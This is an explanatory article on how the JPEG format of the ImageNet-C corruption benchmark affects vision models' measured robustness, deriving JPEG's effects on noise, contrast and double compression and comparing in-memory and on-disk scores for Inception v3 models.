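# JPEG compression of test images and the measured robustness of vision models

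## JPEG, corrupted-image benchmarks and robustness scores

JPEG is a file format that saves space by discarding part of a photograph's data. Researchers often test how well image-recognition models cope with bad pictures by using photographs they have deliberately damaged with noise, blur or artificial fog. The best-known collection of such photographs, ImageNet-C, consists of JPEG files, so every picture also has some compression damage that its makers did not intend. This extra damage can greatly change a model's score. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that one model correctly classified 57% of images with strong random noise, but only 10% when the images came from JPEG files.

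The model was Inception v3, a network from 2016. Most direct comparisons of this kind date from 2019 and 2020, and their results apply to the models of that time.

### Classifiers, test sets and image files

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. For models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the list has 1,000 labels, such as "toucan" or "space shuttle". The model scores every label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct label scores highest, and top-1 error is the remainder, so 57% accuracy is 43% error. Researchers measure both on a test set, which consists of labelled pictures that the model did not train on. The usual test set for ImageNet is called the "validation set" and has 50,000 photographs, so one percentage point of accuracy is 500 pictures.

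Software has to decode an image file into pixel values before a classifier can use it. A lossless format such as PNG preserves these values exactly, as does a raw array, which stores them directly as numbers. JPEG is lossy. It stores small blocks of the picture as mixtures of wave patterns and rounds off the patterns' strengths, so decoding returns values close to the originals but rarely identical. The JPEG quality setting, from 1 to 100, controls how coarse the rounding is, and lower quality gives smaller files and more visible damage. The resulting changes to pixel values, called compression artefacts, appear at low quality as blocks, ringing at edges and smeared colour, though most people would not notice them at high quality.

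### Robustness to corruptions and to adversarial images

"Robustness" has two common meanings in this field. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, $f$ is the classifier, and $c$ is a corruption, such as blur of a given strength, from a set $C$. The formula gives the probability that the classifier correctly labels a random image after a random corruption. The choice of corruption does not depend on the classifier.

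Adversarial robustness is a classifier's worst-case accuracy, measured against an attacker who searches for the change, within a small size limit, that does the most harm to that particular classifier. A model can withstand nearly all random changes of a given size and still fail on a much smaller one that an attacker has searched for. Ford and colleagues give an example with a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value causes an error 1% of the time, then some image that the model gets wrong is only 0.23 away from the clean one. For a small colour picture of 3,072 pixel values, typical noise of that strength moves the image a distance of about 5.54, more than 20 times as far.

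JPEG compression is a corruption in the average-case sense. The encoder works the same way whichever model is used afterwards, and its rounding errors are not chosen to fool a model, so the fall from 57% to 10% happened without an attacker.

### The design of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall into four groups:

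- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper specks.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption type comes at five severities, from barely noticeable to, in some cases, nearly unrecognisable. This gives 75 corrupted versions of 50,000 photographs, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruption also varies within a severity; for instance, each fog image has a different cloud. Models should be trained on ordinary images and the corruptions used only for testing, since training on them would make a model look more robust than it is. ImageNet-C includes one extra type per group for tuning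 (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), so some papers say it has 19 corruptions.

The 2019 paper describes the images as "saved as lightly compressed JPEGs" and adds that an image with Gaussian noise is therefore also slightly corrupted by JPEG. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), has the same 15 corruption types, five severities and formulas, but its description of the dataset omits this statement about JPEGs. The main table of scores is the same in both versions, so the earlier images were probably JPEGs too.

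JPEG is both one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, applied at five increasing severities, and the format in which all the corrupted images are saved. An image in the fog folder therefore has light compression as well as fog, and one in the JPEG folder has been compressed twice, first deliberately and then lightly.

### Corruption error and mCE

A plain average of error rates over the 15 types would let the hardest ones dominate, because fog hides an object far more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of a baseline model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

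$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of $\mathrm{CE}^f_c$. Papers usually multiply by 100. AlexNet then scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The table gives AlexNet's error on each type, averaged over the five severities, next to the corruption errors of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many later papers use as their starting point.

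| Group | Corruption type | AlexNet average error | ResNet-50 corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 |
| Noise | Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 |
| Blur | Glass blur | 82.6% | 89 |
| Blur | Motion blur | 78.6% | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7% | 78 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7% | 75 |
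| Weather | Fog | 81.9% | 66 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5% | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3% | 71 |
| Digital | Elastic | 64.6% | 85 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8% | 77 |
| Digital | JPEG | 60.7% | 77 |

On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80, which means that its average error is 80% of AlexNet's 88.6%, or about 70.9%. Its accuracy is therefore roughly 29%. The whole ResNet-50 column averages 76.9, slightly above the published mCE of 76.7, presumably because the values in the column are rounded.

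Because a model's error on each corruption is divided by AlexNet's, errors caused by JPEG compression affect the mCE more on some corruptions than on others. One extra percentage point of error on brightness, where AlexNet's error is only 56.5%, adds about 1.8 to the corruption error for brightness, while one extra point on impulse noise adds about 1.1 to the corruption error for impulse noise.

Ford and colleagues point out that Hendrycks and Dietterich's scores come from the JPEG files, so the baseline AlexNet errors already include whatever harm the compression did to AlexNet. If a model had an average error of 71% on Gaussian noise from the files and 66% on the same noise without the extra compression, dividing by AlexNet's published error of 88.6% would give corruption errors of 80 and 74.5. Someone who saw only those two scores might credit the difference to a new training method, even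 though the model is the same.

The benchmark also includes a relative corruption error, which measures how much a model's error rises from clean to corrupted images, as a percentage of AlexNet's rise. ResNet-50 has 23.9% error on clean images and AlexNet 43.5%. Gaussian noise adds 47.0 points to ResNet-50's error and 45.1 to AlexNet's. ResNet-50's relative score is therefore 104, slightly worse than AlexNet's despite its higher accuracy. However, only the corrupted images go through the final JPEG save, so the rise attributed to noise includes any rise caused by compression.

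How much compression hurts accuracy depends on the network. SqueezeNet, a very small model, has a clean error of 41.8%, close to AlexNet's, and most of its corruption errors are within ten points of AlexNet's 100. Its score on the JPEG corruption is 134, or about 81% error against AlexNet's 61%. This corruption is heavier than the light compression of the benchmark's files, so the gap may not be as large elsewhere in the benchmark. Still, two models with similar clean error can have very different error on JPEG images, so one cannot assume that the file format affects every model equally and cancels out in a ranking.

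Some results on these corruptions are not mCEs, which require all 15 types at all five severities. *Beyond calibration* (2022) includes a test with one randomly chosen corruption per image, always at severity 5. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) scores models on random subsets of 100,000 images at each severity, drawn from all 19 types. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tests models that handle both images and text on Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression. It includes JPEG compression because that is the type such models are most likely to encounter in practice. *SwordBench* (2026) uses the image-and-text model CLIP and concentrates on Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4. It leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. The corruptions are still used on recent models, but these experiments address other questions and do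 not repeat the 2019 comparison.

### Released files and in-memory corruption

One way to run the benchmark is to download the released JPEG files, decode them and pass the pixels to the model. The Python library TorchUncertainty does this for ImageNet-C, fetching five archives: noise, blur, weather, digital and extra.

The other way is to corrupt images in memory. The test program loads an ordinary validation image, applies the corruption and passes the result directly to the model. A package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, provides a function that takes an image, a corruption type and a severity, and returns a corrupted image of the same shape. The intended corruption is the same as in the released files, but this method skips the final JPEG save.

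The benchmark's README, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, strongly recommends the JPEG files over computing corruptions in memory, "so that evaluation is deterministic and consistent". Everyone who uses the released files tests on identical pixels. Images corrupted in memory can differ between runs, because noise is random unless researchers fix the random seed, and different software can implement the same corruption differently. In-memory corruptions can also be hard to set up. Ford and colleagues could not compute motion blur, snow or frost this way because they had trouble installing the required software.

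Identical pixels make scores repeatable but do not separate the effect of noise from the effect of noise followed by JPEG. A researcher who wants to know about noise alone needs the in-memory test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the in-memory and on-disk versions as different tests. Its list of 38 corruption types includes 18 that appear twice, once "in memory" and once "on disk". The versions differ in more than JPEG compression, since the in-memory ones run on the project's own fast code and the on-disk ones are the public files. A difference between the two scores could in principle come from the code as well as from JPEG.

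The same researchers released CIFAR-10-C, a companion benchmark of much smaller images, as raw arrays instead of JPEGs. Ford and colleagues note that saving those files added no further noise.

### What "uncompressed" means

Papers on this subject often call the in-memory images "uncompressed", but this is accurate only for the last step, because ImageNet photographs were already JPEGs before the corruption. Most were saved at quality 96, according to Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) in *Fake or JPEG?*. The loose usage is older than ImageNet-C. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compresses ImageNet pictures at various settings and treats quality 100 as "the original uncompressed image". Here, "uncompressed" means only "not compressed again after the corruption".

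Even light JPEG compression, such as quality 96, can affect a neural network. Grommelt and colleagues studied networks trained to tell real photographs from AI-generated pictures, using training data in which only the real photographs were JPEGs. One such network recognised 80.4% of real face photographs as real when they were lossless PNGs. After JPEG compression of the same photographs, it recognised 94.8% at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60. The network had partly learned to detect JPEG. Recognising objects is a different task, so those percentages do not carry over to ImageNet-C, but a network can evidently pick up traces of compression even at quality 95.

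Shrinking the images before the test probably removes some of the artefacts of their original compression, because it blends neighbouring pixels. ImageNet photographs average 482 × 415 pixels, and classifiers such as ResNet-50 usually receive 224 × 224. *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks* (2020) uses this effect to imitate pictures that were never compressed, by shrinking large Flickr JPEGs, which average 1933 × 1592 pixels, to roughly ImageNet size.

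In both tests, the photograph was compressed as a JPEG before the corruption was added, so this first compression could not affect the added noise or fog. The tests differ because the released files were compressed again after the corruption was added, and the rounding in that second compression acts on the photograph and the corruption together.

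## What JPEG does to an image that is already corrupted

A JPEG encoder processes corruption in the same way as the rest of the image. It stores broad changes in brightness quite precisely, but stores colour and fine detail less precisely to save space, because people notice errors there least. Random colour noise adds a lot of colour variation and fine detail, fog adds little of either, and lowering the contrast makes everything in the picture fainter. The same light compression therefore affects these corruptions differently, and much of the difference follows from the encoder's arithmetic.

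### The steps of JPEG coding

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, into one brightness value and two colour values:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, \qquad C_b = 128 + 0.564\,(B - Y), \qquad C_r = 128 + 0.713\,(R - Y)$$

A grey pixel has $R = G = B$, so both its colour values are 128.

The next step, chroma subsampling, is optional but common. The encoder replaces the colour values in each 2×2 square of pixels with their average, while every pixel keeps its own brightness. This discards three quarters of the colour values. libjpeg, a library that many programs use to write JPEGs, does this by default.

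The encoder then subtracts 128 from all values and cuts the brightness picture and the two colour pictures into blocks of 8×8. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block, which rewrites the 64 values $f(x,y)$ as strengths of 64 wave patterns:

$$F(u,v) = \frac{a(u)\,a(v)}{4} \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here $a(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $a$ is 1 otherwise. The strengths $F(u,v)$ are called coefficients. $F(0,0)$ is eight times the block's average, and higher $u$ and $v$ correspond to finer patterns, or higher frequencies. The DCT loses no information, and the squares of the 64 coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the 64 values. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 30 in each pixel therefore has a standard deviation of 30 in each coefficient.

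The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size $Q(u,v)$ from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number, which loses information. The decoder multiplies that number by the same step. With a step of 30, a coefficient of 100 becomes 3 and decodes as 90, while any coefficient smaller than 15 in magnitude becomes 0. The error is at most half a step. An error of 15 in one coefficient changes no pixel by more than 4 levels out of 255, so people rarely notice it. The encoder then packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss.

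The quality setting controls the step sizes. As *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) points out, it is a convention of JPEG software and not part of the JPEG standard, and the file does not record it. In libjpeg, a quality of $q$ gives a scale factor $S$, which multiplies the entries $T$ of two example tables printed in the standard, one for brightness and one for colour:

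$$S = \begin{cases} 5000/q & q < 50 \\ 200 - 2q & q \ge 50 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad Q = \left\lfloor \frac{S\,T + 50}{100} \right\rfloor$$

The result is at least 1 and, in ordinary files, at most 255. At quality 85, $S$ is 30, so the entry $T = 16$ for a block's average brightness gives a step of $530/100$, rounded down to 5. The table shows this and two other brightness entries at several quality settings.

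| Quality | $S$ | Step for block average ($T = 16$) | Step for finest side-to-side pattern ($T = 61$) | Step for finest diagonal pattern ($T = 99$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 85 | 30 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | 16 | 61 | 99 |
| 25 | 200 | 32 | 122 | 198 |
| 7 | 714 | 114 | 255 | 255 |

At quality 85 the brightness steps run from 3 to 36. Colour is coarser, and 51 of the 64 colour coefficients have a step of 30. At quality 96, which Grommelt and colleagues report for most ImageNet photographs, the brightness steps run only from 1 to 10.

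Hendrycks and Dietterich do not state the quality setting or subsampling mode used for the lightly compressed ImageNet-C files, so quality 85 with 2×2 colour averaging is only an illustration of light compression. Anyone with the released files can find the real settings, because a JPEG file stores its quantisation tables and the resolution of its colour data.

The Python library yamle contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's corruption code, which gives the strength of each corruption at each severity level. These settings and the JPEG formulas are enough to predict what JPEG compression does to noise, low contrast and the benchmark's own JPEG corruption. The predictions are derivations, so each needs an experiment to check it.

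### Noise that differs between colour channels

In yamle's code, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The code draws a separate random number for each pixel's red, green and blue values. Shot noise and impulse noise also vary independently between the three channels, so roughly the same reasoning applies to them.

If the noise in each channel has standard deviation $\sigma$, the conversion formulas give brightness noise of $0.67\sigma$ and colour noise of $0.62\sigma$ in $C_b$ and $0.66\sigma$ in $C_r$. The brightness noise mostly survives. Rounding with steps between 3 and 36 adds a mean squared error of about 34, which is 18% of the brightness noise's mean square at severity 1, 4% at severity 3 and under 1% at severity 5.

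JPEG removes much more of the colour noise. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, which leaves only a quarter of the energy. Rounding then sets many of the weakened coefficients to zero. The table shows what happens to noise in $C_r$, ignoring the clipping of values below 0 or above 255, which weakens strong noise somewhat.

| Severity | Noise per channel ($\sigma$, out of 255) | $C_r$ noise before averaging | $C_r$ noise after averaging | Coefficients that survive a step of 30, with averaging | Same, without averaging |
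|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 3% | 26% |
| 2 | 30.6 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 14% | 46% |
| 3 | 45.9 | 30.2 | 15.1 | 32% | 62% |
| 4 | 66.3 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 49% | 73% |
| 5 | 96.9 | 63.7 | 31.8 | 64% | 81% |

At severity 3, nearly all of the surviving third become exactly 30 or −30. The colour noise becomes fewer but stronger wave patterns, each spread across a 16×16-pixel area of the picture.

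The averaging also changes how the noise in different places is related. Write $n_R$ for the original noise in a pixel's red value, $y$ for its brightness noise, and a bar for the average over a 2×2 square. If the decoder simply copies the averaged colour back to all four pixels, the red noise after decoding is

$$n_R' = y + \overline{n_R - y}$$

and green and blue follow the same pattern. The variance of each is $\tfrac{3}{4}(0.447\sigma^2) + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^2 = 0.585\sigma^2$, so colour averaging alone removes about 41% of the noise energy. The noise in any two channels of the same pixel, which used to be independent, now has a correlation of 0.57, because the channels share the same brightness noise. The noise in the red values of two pixels in the same square has a correlation of 0.24. Many decoders blend the colours of neighbouring squares instead of copying them, which spreads the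 correlation further.

These numbers suggest that a noise-trained model should lose more accuracy from compression than an ordinary one. Unlike an ordinary model, it is trained on noise that is independent between channels and pixels, so it can learn to rely on that independence, which compression removes.

Compression might also do little harm, because the compressed picture has less noise than the original and colour averaging leaves the average of each 2×2 square unchanged. If a network coped with noise just by averaging over larger patches, those averages would barely change, and its accuracy might even improve. The prediction therefore depends on the network using finer details of the noise, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether it does or how many points of accuracy it would lose. Ford and colleagues did find that, on noisy images from the released files, their noise-trained model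 lost far more accuracy than their ordinary one, as predicted, but other explanations could produce the same result.

A direct way to test whether colour averaging is the main cause is to save the same noisy images twice at the same quality, with and without chroma subsampling. If it is, accuracy should largely recover without subsampling. The noise should be strong, because at severity 1 rounding alone removes about three quarters of the fine colour coefficients, so turning off the averaging would not bring back independent noise. One could also apply only the 2×2 colour averaging in memory, without rounding, or use grey noise, which adds the same random number to red, green and blue. Grey noise has no colour component to lose, so compressing it should make much less difference.

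### Detail that low contrast has made faint

The contrast corruption in yamle's code multiplies each pixel's difference from its channel's average over the whole image by a factor, then adds the average back. The factor is 0.4 at severity 1 and 0.05 at severity 5. The JPEG coefficients for detail within a block shrink by the same factor. At severity 5, a coefficient of 100 becomes 5, which JPEG rounds to zero if the quantization step is 30.

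Before JPEG rounding, the detail is faint but still present, so a program could multiply the contrast of the image in memory by 20 and recover most of the photograph. This works reasonably well even if the pixels have been rounded to whole numbers, which changes a coefficient by only about 0.3 on average. It no longer works after JPEG rounding, because the coefficients that held the detail have been rounded to zero.

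Shrinking a coefficient by a factor $c$ and then rounding with step $Q$ has the same effect as rounding the original coefficient with step $Q/c$. At severity 3, where $c$ is 0.2, saving at quality 85 loses as much detail as saving the full-contrast photograph with steps five times larger. Those steps correspond to $S = 150$ instead of 30, or a quality of about 33. The table gives the corresponding numbers for each severity.

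| Severity | Contrast factor | Smallest original coefficient that survives a step of 30 | Quality that would do similar damage at full contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 37.5 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 75 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 150 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 300 | 8 |

At severity 5, "light" compression damages a low-contrast picture about as much as the benchmark's deliberate JPEG corruption does at its harshest settings, qualities 10 and 7. If anything, the last two rows understate the damage to fine detail, because ordinary JPEG files cannot have a step above 255, while scaling contrast by 0.05 turns a step of 30 into an effective step of 600.

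Fog has a milder version of the same problem. The code adds a cloud pattern and then scales the result down to fit the original range. If the picture contains pure white, the photograph keeps 40% of its contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5, which is comparable to compressing the full-contrast photograph at qualities of roughly 63 and 42. The comparison is less exact than for plain contrast, because JPEG rounds the sum of the photograph and the cloud. A coefficient that would round to zero by itself can stay nonzero if the cloud pushes it past half a quantization step.

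JPEG compression should reduce every model's accuracy on low-contrast images, because the detail it removes is no longer available to any of them. A loss is not guaranteed, since a model that never used that detail, or that already gets nearly everything wrong, has little accuracy to lose. Ford and colleagues found a loss at all five contrast severities for both models they tested.

A researcher could test this explanation by reversing the order of the two operations. For severities 1, 2 and 3, they would save the original photographs at quality 63, 50 and 33, respectively, and then reduce the contrast in memory. If rounding explains the loss, accuracy should be close to that on images whose contrast was reduced before they were saved at quality 85. Low-contrast images saved as PNGs would provide a baseline without JPEG compression.

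### The JPEG corruption, compressed twice

For the benchmark's own JPEG corruption, yamle's code uses qualities of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7 for the five severities. Saving the result again as a JPEG at quality 85 should do little further damage, because the first compression is much coarser.

At quality 25, the step for a block's average brightness is 32, so the first compression rounds that coefficient to a multiple of 32, such as 64. At quality 85, the step is 5, so the second compression rounds $64/5 = 12.8$ to 13, which decodes as 65. This changes the coefficient by 1. The largest possible change is 2.5 in the second compression, compared with 16 in the first. For the finest diagonal pattern, the largest possible changes are 15 in the second compression and 99 in the first. Most fine coefficients are already zero after the first compression, and they stay zero in the second.

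This assumes that both compressions divide the picture into the same 8×8 blocks. If someone crops or resizes the picture in between, the second set of blocks may no longer line up with the first, and coefficients that were zero become nonzero. Colour is also less exact than brightness, because a decoder that blends neighbouring colour samples does not return exactly the values that the encoder averaged.

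A light second compression should not change scores much on the JPEG corruption, so every model should score nearly the same whether the images are corrupted in memory or loaded from the released files. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* includes the JPEG corruption in both forms, which makes it a useful control. A large gap between the two would point to differences in the software.

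### Measured spectra before and after compression

The calculations above follow single coefficients through one illustrative setting. Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Image Compression*, measured compression errors over whole image collections. They applied the 15 benchmark corruptions at five severities to two sets of photographs, CLIC (428 test images) and Kodak (24). They then compressed the results with JPEG, the newer JPEG2000 and neural networks trained to compress images. For each method, they subtracted each compressed image from its input and computed the average spectrum of the differences, which gives the amount of error at each frequency.

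On clean photographs, JPEG's errors form a ring in the spectrum because they are large at intermediate frequencies and small at the lowest and highest. The quantisation table could explain this pattern. It uses small steps for broad patterns, which keeps their errors small. It uses large steps for the finest patterns, but a typical photograph has so little fine detail that setting it to zero changes little. The largest errors come in between, where the steps are already coarse and the photograph still contains detail that they can remove. Heavier compression increased the errors in the ring but did not move it.

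The error depended heavily on the corruption. Lieberman and colleagues measured it as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale in decibels where higher values mean the output is closer to the input. On clean photographs the methods ranged from about 28 to 42 decibels, which corresponds to typical errors of about 10 down to 2 levels out of 255. Snow, which consists mostly of low frequencies, gave similar results. Glass blur compressed even better than clean photographs because blurring removes the fine detail that is hard to store.

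Compression preserved shot noise far less well. At severity 1 the PSNR was only in the low 20s of decibels, an error of about 20 levels. At severity 5 no method exceeded 14 decibels, an error of at least about 50 levels. Most of the noise was therefore missing or altered after compression. Colour averaging alone would limit a mid-grey picture with severity-1 shot noise to a similar PSNR, about 23 decibels. However, the other methods scored about as badly as JPEG, so the low scores cannot be attributed to colour averaging in particular. All the methods used at most about 2 bits per pixel, compared with 24 in an uncompressed colour picture, which is too few to store random noise accurately.

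A small compression error does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy. JPEG reproduced glass-blurred images almost perfectly in these tests, yet Ford and colleagues' ordinary model lost about seven points of accuracy on glass blur with the released files. Either small errors in blurred images affect a classifier considerably, or something besides compression differed between the two versions.

Lieberman and colleagues also tested an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet-C images at severity 3, before and after JPEG compression at three strengths. The typical errors from compressing clean photographs were about 4, 6 and 7 levels. All three strengths reduced accuracy on clean images. On corruptions with a lot of high-frequency content, such as noise, the lightest compression reduced accuracy, but the two heavier ones improved it. Heavier rounding sets more of the noise to zero, and for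 an ordinary model this can outweigh the lost detail. None of the three strengths improved accuracy on low- or mid-frequency corruptions.

This fits the derivation for noise, including the counterargument that compression removes noise as well as changing it, and so can help a model that never adapted to noise. The starting images were probably the released ImageNet-C files, which had already been lightly compressed once. If so, the experiment measured the effect of a second compression rather than the difference between compressed and uncompressed images.

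### The frequencies that disturb different models

An error matters only if the model is sensitive to it, and sensitivity varies between models. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured this sensitivity by adding one wave pattern at a time to photographs. The patterns had the same total strength and differed only in frequency and direction. The model's error rate for each pattern is one point on a heat map of its weaknesses.

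Three versions of ResNet-50 were tested on the full ImageNet validation set. The ordinary version was highly sensitive to changes at all but the lowest frequencies. Adding some single wave patterns pushed its error rate above 90%, although a person could still recognise the pictures. The version trained on images with Gaussian noise, at standard deviations up to 0.4, was much more robust at higher frequencies but worse at the lowest ones. The version trained with AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen changes to the training images, tolerated the widest range of low and middle frequencies.

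A test on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, using random noise restricted to a band of frequencies, showed the same trade-off. The ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one when the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, but the noise-trained model did much better with high-frequency noise. Yin and colleagues concluded that noise training makes a model rely more on low frequencies. This would explain why noise training helps with noise, which is spread over all frequencies, and hurts with fog and contrast, which mostly change low frequencies.

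For JPEG, this suggests that noise-trained models should lose less accuracy than ordinary models when compression removes faint detail, since they depend on it less. Ford and colleagues' contrast scores fit this prediction, with a smaller loss for the noise-trained model at every severity. On noisy images, however, noise-trained models lost the most, which frequency alone does not explain. Colour averaging mainly removes high-frequency noise, and JPEG's rounding errors in brightness are largest in fine detail, where these models are robust, so compression should hardly have affected them. A better candidate explanation is that JPEG makes the noise no longer independent between channels and pixels, because a heat map made from single wave patterns does not measure this change.

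Yin and colleagues themselves found a similar limit to the frequency explanation. They created random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the benchmark's fog, and trained a CIFAR-10 model on it. The model became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but less robust to the fog, with 46% accuracy at severity 5 compared with 74% for an ordinary model. The noise and the fog had matching spectra but different structure, and training on the noise did not prepare the model for the fog. The same could be true of noise before and after JPEG compression.

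These heat maps come from ResNet-50, a 2015 design, and, for the smaller images, a similar network from 2016. Models from 2025 and 2026 have different architectures and far more varied training data, often including many low-quality JPEGs, so they may be vulnerable to different frequencies. The coefficients that JPEG has rounded to zero are lost whichever model reads the file.

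## The same corruptions tested in memory and from released JPEG files

The rounding arithmetic predicts that compression should reduce accuracy on noisy images more for a noise-trained model than for an ordinary one, reduce every model's accuracy on low-contrast images, and have little effect on the benchmark's own JPEG corruption. Ford and colleagues tested two models on both versions of ImageNet-C, and their results match the predictions for noise and contrast. But accuracy on the JPEG corruption fell by 6 to 8 points, which light compression cannot easily explain, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

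### Two models, each tested twice

Both models are Inception v3 networks that Ford and colleagues trained from scratch. They trained the plain model on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the noise-trained model on the same photographs with Gaussian noise added. They chose the noise's standard deviation at random for each image, between 0 and 0.4. On clean test images, the plain model scored 75.9% and the noise-trained model scored 74.2%.

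They ran the benchmark's public code on the ImageNet validation images for the in-memory test and used the released JPEG files for the other. Motion blur, snow and frost would not run in memory, so only 12 of the 15 corruption types have scores from both tests. The detailed scores are all multiples of 0.002%, which is one image in 50,000, so the tests evidently used the whole validation set. With that many images, the sampling error of a score at one severity is only about 0.2 points. But they tested just one trained model of each kind, and a difference of a point or so between models might disappear with retraining.

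These figures come from the January 2019 preprint. Ford and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year, with Gilmer as first author. The conference abstract contains no ImageNet-C scores. In it, they recommend testing defences on noisy images, whereas in the preprint's abstract they had recommended benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reprinted all of the preprint's scores for the released files.

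### The loss on noisy images

On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the noise-trained model scored 57% in memory and 10% from the files. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.38, near the top of the range used in training. Ford and colleagues illustrate the drop with a noisy photograph of a space shuttle. The model labelled the in-memory version correctly with 99% confidence but labelled the JPEG version "submarine" with 52% confidence, although a person can barely tell the two apart.

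Severity 5 is an extreme case. Over all five severities, the noise-trained model averaged 67.5% in memory and 40.3% from the files. Without severity 5, the averages work out to about 70% and 48%, still a loss of 22 points. The plain model's average on Gaussian noise fell only from 40.3% to 36.6%.

Training on Gaussian noise improved the Gaussian noise score by 27 points when the images were tested in memory, but by less than 4 when they were loaded from the released JPEG files. The file scores alone would suggest that this training hardly helps with Gaussian noise.

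The table gives the scores for every type, as percentages averaged over the five severities. A dash means that there is no in-memory score.

| Corruption type | Plain, in memory | Plain, files | Change | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, files | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | −3.7 | 67.5 | 40.3 | −27.2 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | −4.4 | 67.5 | 38.8 | −28.7 |
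| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | −3.3 | 66.4 | 37.7 | −28.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | −9.2 | 43.4 | 32.9 | −10.5 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | −7.1 | 39.4 | 29.8 | −9.6 |
| Motion blur | – | 35.3 | – | – | 35.3 | – |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | −1.5 | 33.0 | 33.1 | +0.1 |
| Snow | – | 33.1 | – | – | 36.6 | – |
| Frost | – | 34.0 | – | – | 43.5 | – |
| Fog | 60.0 | 52.4 | −7.6 | 54.0 | 52.3 | −1.7 |
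| Brightness | 68.6 | 66.0 | −2.6 | 68.8 | 67.1 | −1.7 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 35.9 | −9.3 | 39.0 | 35.8 | −3.2 |
| Elastic | 46.8 | 47.8 | +1.0 | 51.6 | 52.2 | +0.6 |
| Pixelation | 42.8 | 38.2 | −4.6 | 51.8 | 47.0 | −4.8 |
| JPEG | 56.2 | 50.0 | −6.2 | 63.6 | 55.5 | −8.1 |
| Average of the 11 matched types | 45.0 | 40.0 | −5.0 | 52.6 | 43.8 | −8.8 |

### Averages over the same corruptions

Ford and colleagues also give overall averages. The plain model averaged 45.0% in memory and 38.8% from the files, and the noise-trained model averaged 52.6% and 42.7%. All four averages leave out Gaussian noise, presumably because one of the models had trained on it. The in-memory and file averages are not quite comparable, because the in-memory ones cover 11 corruption types and the file ones cover those 11 plus motion blur, snow and frost. The plain model averaged only 34% on those three, which lowers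 its file average for a reason unrelated to JPEG.

The last row of the table uses the same 11 corruption types throughout. On these, the plain model did 5.0 points worse with the files than in memory, and the noise-trained model did 8.8 points worse. The benefit of noise training fell by about half, from 7.6 points to 3.9.

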